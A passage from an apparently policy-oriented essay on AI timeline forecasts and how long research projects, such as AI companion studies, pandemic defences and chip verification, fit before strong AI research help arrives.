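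The plan also takes serial time. If each generation needs 80 days of training and 30 days of safety assessment, four generations take 440 days, however fast the AI does the rest of the work. Skipping the assessments would save 120 of those days, but each generation would then rely on an AI that nobody had checked.

### Forecasts of different milestones

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

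Their main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. They attribute part of this, a 1.7-fold acceleration, to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also to doubt the model behind the forecasts. Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, and some of the methods depend on staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

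*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

The latest dates come from a panel surveyed in April and May, before METR's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would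 agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) was 2047.

The panel may have underestimated recent progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 80% of software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model. But the panel's definition covers many occupations besides software.

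These forecasts could all be roughly right, because an AI that excels at AI research might arrive years before one that is affordable and excellent in every office job. None of them directly gives a deferral window, so the next table rests on assumed ones:

- **Fast case:** strong help arrives at the end of 2027 and answers are due at the end of 2028, a window of 12 months.
- **Middle case:** answers are due when Erdil expects full automation, at the end of 2040, and strong help arrives 48 months earlier.
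- **Slow case:** answers are due at the panel's date of 2050, and strong help arrives 72 months earlier.

| Question | Estimated total, months | Fast case, 12 months | Middle case, 48 months | Slow case, 72 months | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | 39 | late | fits | fits | No, people already use them |
| Dangerous biology | 10 | fits | fits | fits | No, companies need results for current releases |
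| Human judges | 7 | fits | fits | fits | No, the answer is due before AI takes over research |
| Pandemic defences | 37 | late | fits | fits | No, a pandemic could start in any year |
| Verification | 58 | late | late | fits | Yes, large-scale work could start later |
| Moral status | 40 | late | fits | fits | Yes for laws, no for surveys |
| Model experiments | 5 | fits | fits | fits | No, most can wait in every case |
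| Alignment theory | 30 | late | fits | fits | Yes, nearly all of it can wait |

The verdicts on verification, laws on moral status and alignment theory change with the forecast. The other five stay the same, because either the project is short or something other than the arrival of advanced AI sets the deadline. For example, a pandemic in 2031 would be just as dangerous even if full automation were still nine years away.

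A project that does not fit the window must start before strong help arrives, but not necessarily in 2026. In the middle case, verification would have to begin around 2035. A government might still start now if it wants a treaty sooner, or if it fears that the few companies able to change most of the world's chips will lose that ability.

The length of the assumed windows matters as much as the dates. If full automation came in 2040 but strong research help arrived only a year before, five questions would be too slow to leave to AI, as in the fast case. People would need to start work on those questions in the mid-2030s, and to recognise in time that strong help was close.

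### Spreading work across possible dates

A planner does not have to assume one of these cases. In *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Patel reports that by late November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. If a leading forecaster's dates can move by years within months, planning everything around the latest figure is risky.

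Projects that take years lose less of their expected value than people tend to assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AI might come too soon, but many people now working on the largest risks have told him that it inspired them.

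The discount is larger on more recent forecasts. Averaging Erdil's 20% with Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50% gives at least a 35% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If an explosion made later results useless, a five-year study starting now would keep at most 65% of its value. A one-year study that was half as informative and had a 90% chance of finishing in time would be worth 45% as much as a five-year study that was certain to finish in time. The five-year study is therefore better unless its chance of finishing too late exceeds 55%.

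Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies, because people are least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. People already working on AI risk may do it too much and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. If someone's best option before considering AI would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after taking AI into account. Work done now also matters more if few other people are doing it yet.

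Projects aimed at later dates should depend less on present circumstances. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, and export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. A verification device that works only with one American company's chips would then be little use, while open standards and trained inspectors could still help. Research on AI companions should likewise record features such as memory and flattery, which will probably outlast any one product.

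A funder could first pay for work that would be impossible later in the fast case, such as recording baselines, agreeing on thresholds and setting up a standing biology trial. It could then fund long studies whose deadlines don't depend on AI forecasts, such as studies of AI companions and pandemic defences. Small teams could continue work on theory and verification, and receive more money if the evidence shifts towards an early date.

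### When even an immediate start is too late

Someone who believes the fast case can object that a long study is pointless because it will finish too late even if it starts tomorrow, and this is correct for the full companion study. A team that starts in January 2027 needs four months to set up the study, two to recruit people and 24 to follow them. After a month of analysis and a year of uptake, the result affects a decision in August 2030, 20 months after the deadline.

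Interim results can still arrive in time. The team could report the three-month effects in November 2027 and the one-year effects in August 2028. If officials have prepared well enough to act within three months, the one-year result can inform a decision in November 2028. It can show whether loneliness or dependence is still growing after a year, though not effects that take two years to appear. The team should register the dates and measures for these reports at the start.

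Baselines are worth collecting even though the follow-up may never happen. The fast case could be wrong, and even if it is right, people will probably still be making decisions about companions after 2028. A first survey costs much less than the full study, and the team can decide each year whether to continue. If progress slows, the team will already have its starting measurements.

Decision-makers may also have to act before the evidence is complete. Suppose a temporary limit on relationship-seeking AI companions for children would cost $20M in lost benefits and prevent $400M of harm if the feared effect is real. The limit is worth its cost if the chance of the effect is above 5%. The case for acting early is strongest when a mistaken limit is easy to lift and the harm would be hard to undo.

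Slowing AI development would extend the deadline. Lifland and colleagues call for developers to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced AI, and then for an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher. A 20-month delay would let the full companion study inform the decision. It would also allow more time for trials of pandemic defences and work on verification. But children would keep using existing companions during the delay, so regulators would still have to decide before the two-year results arrived whether to limit those products.
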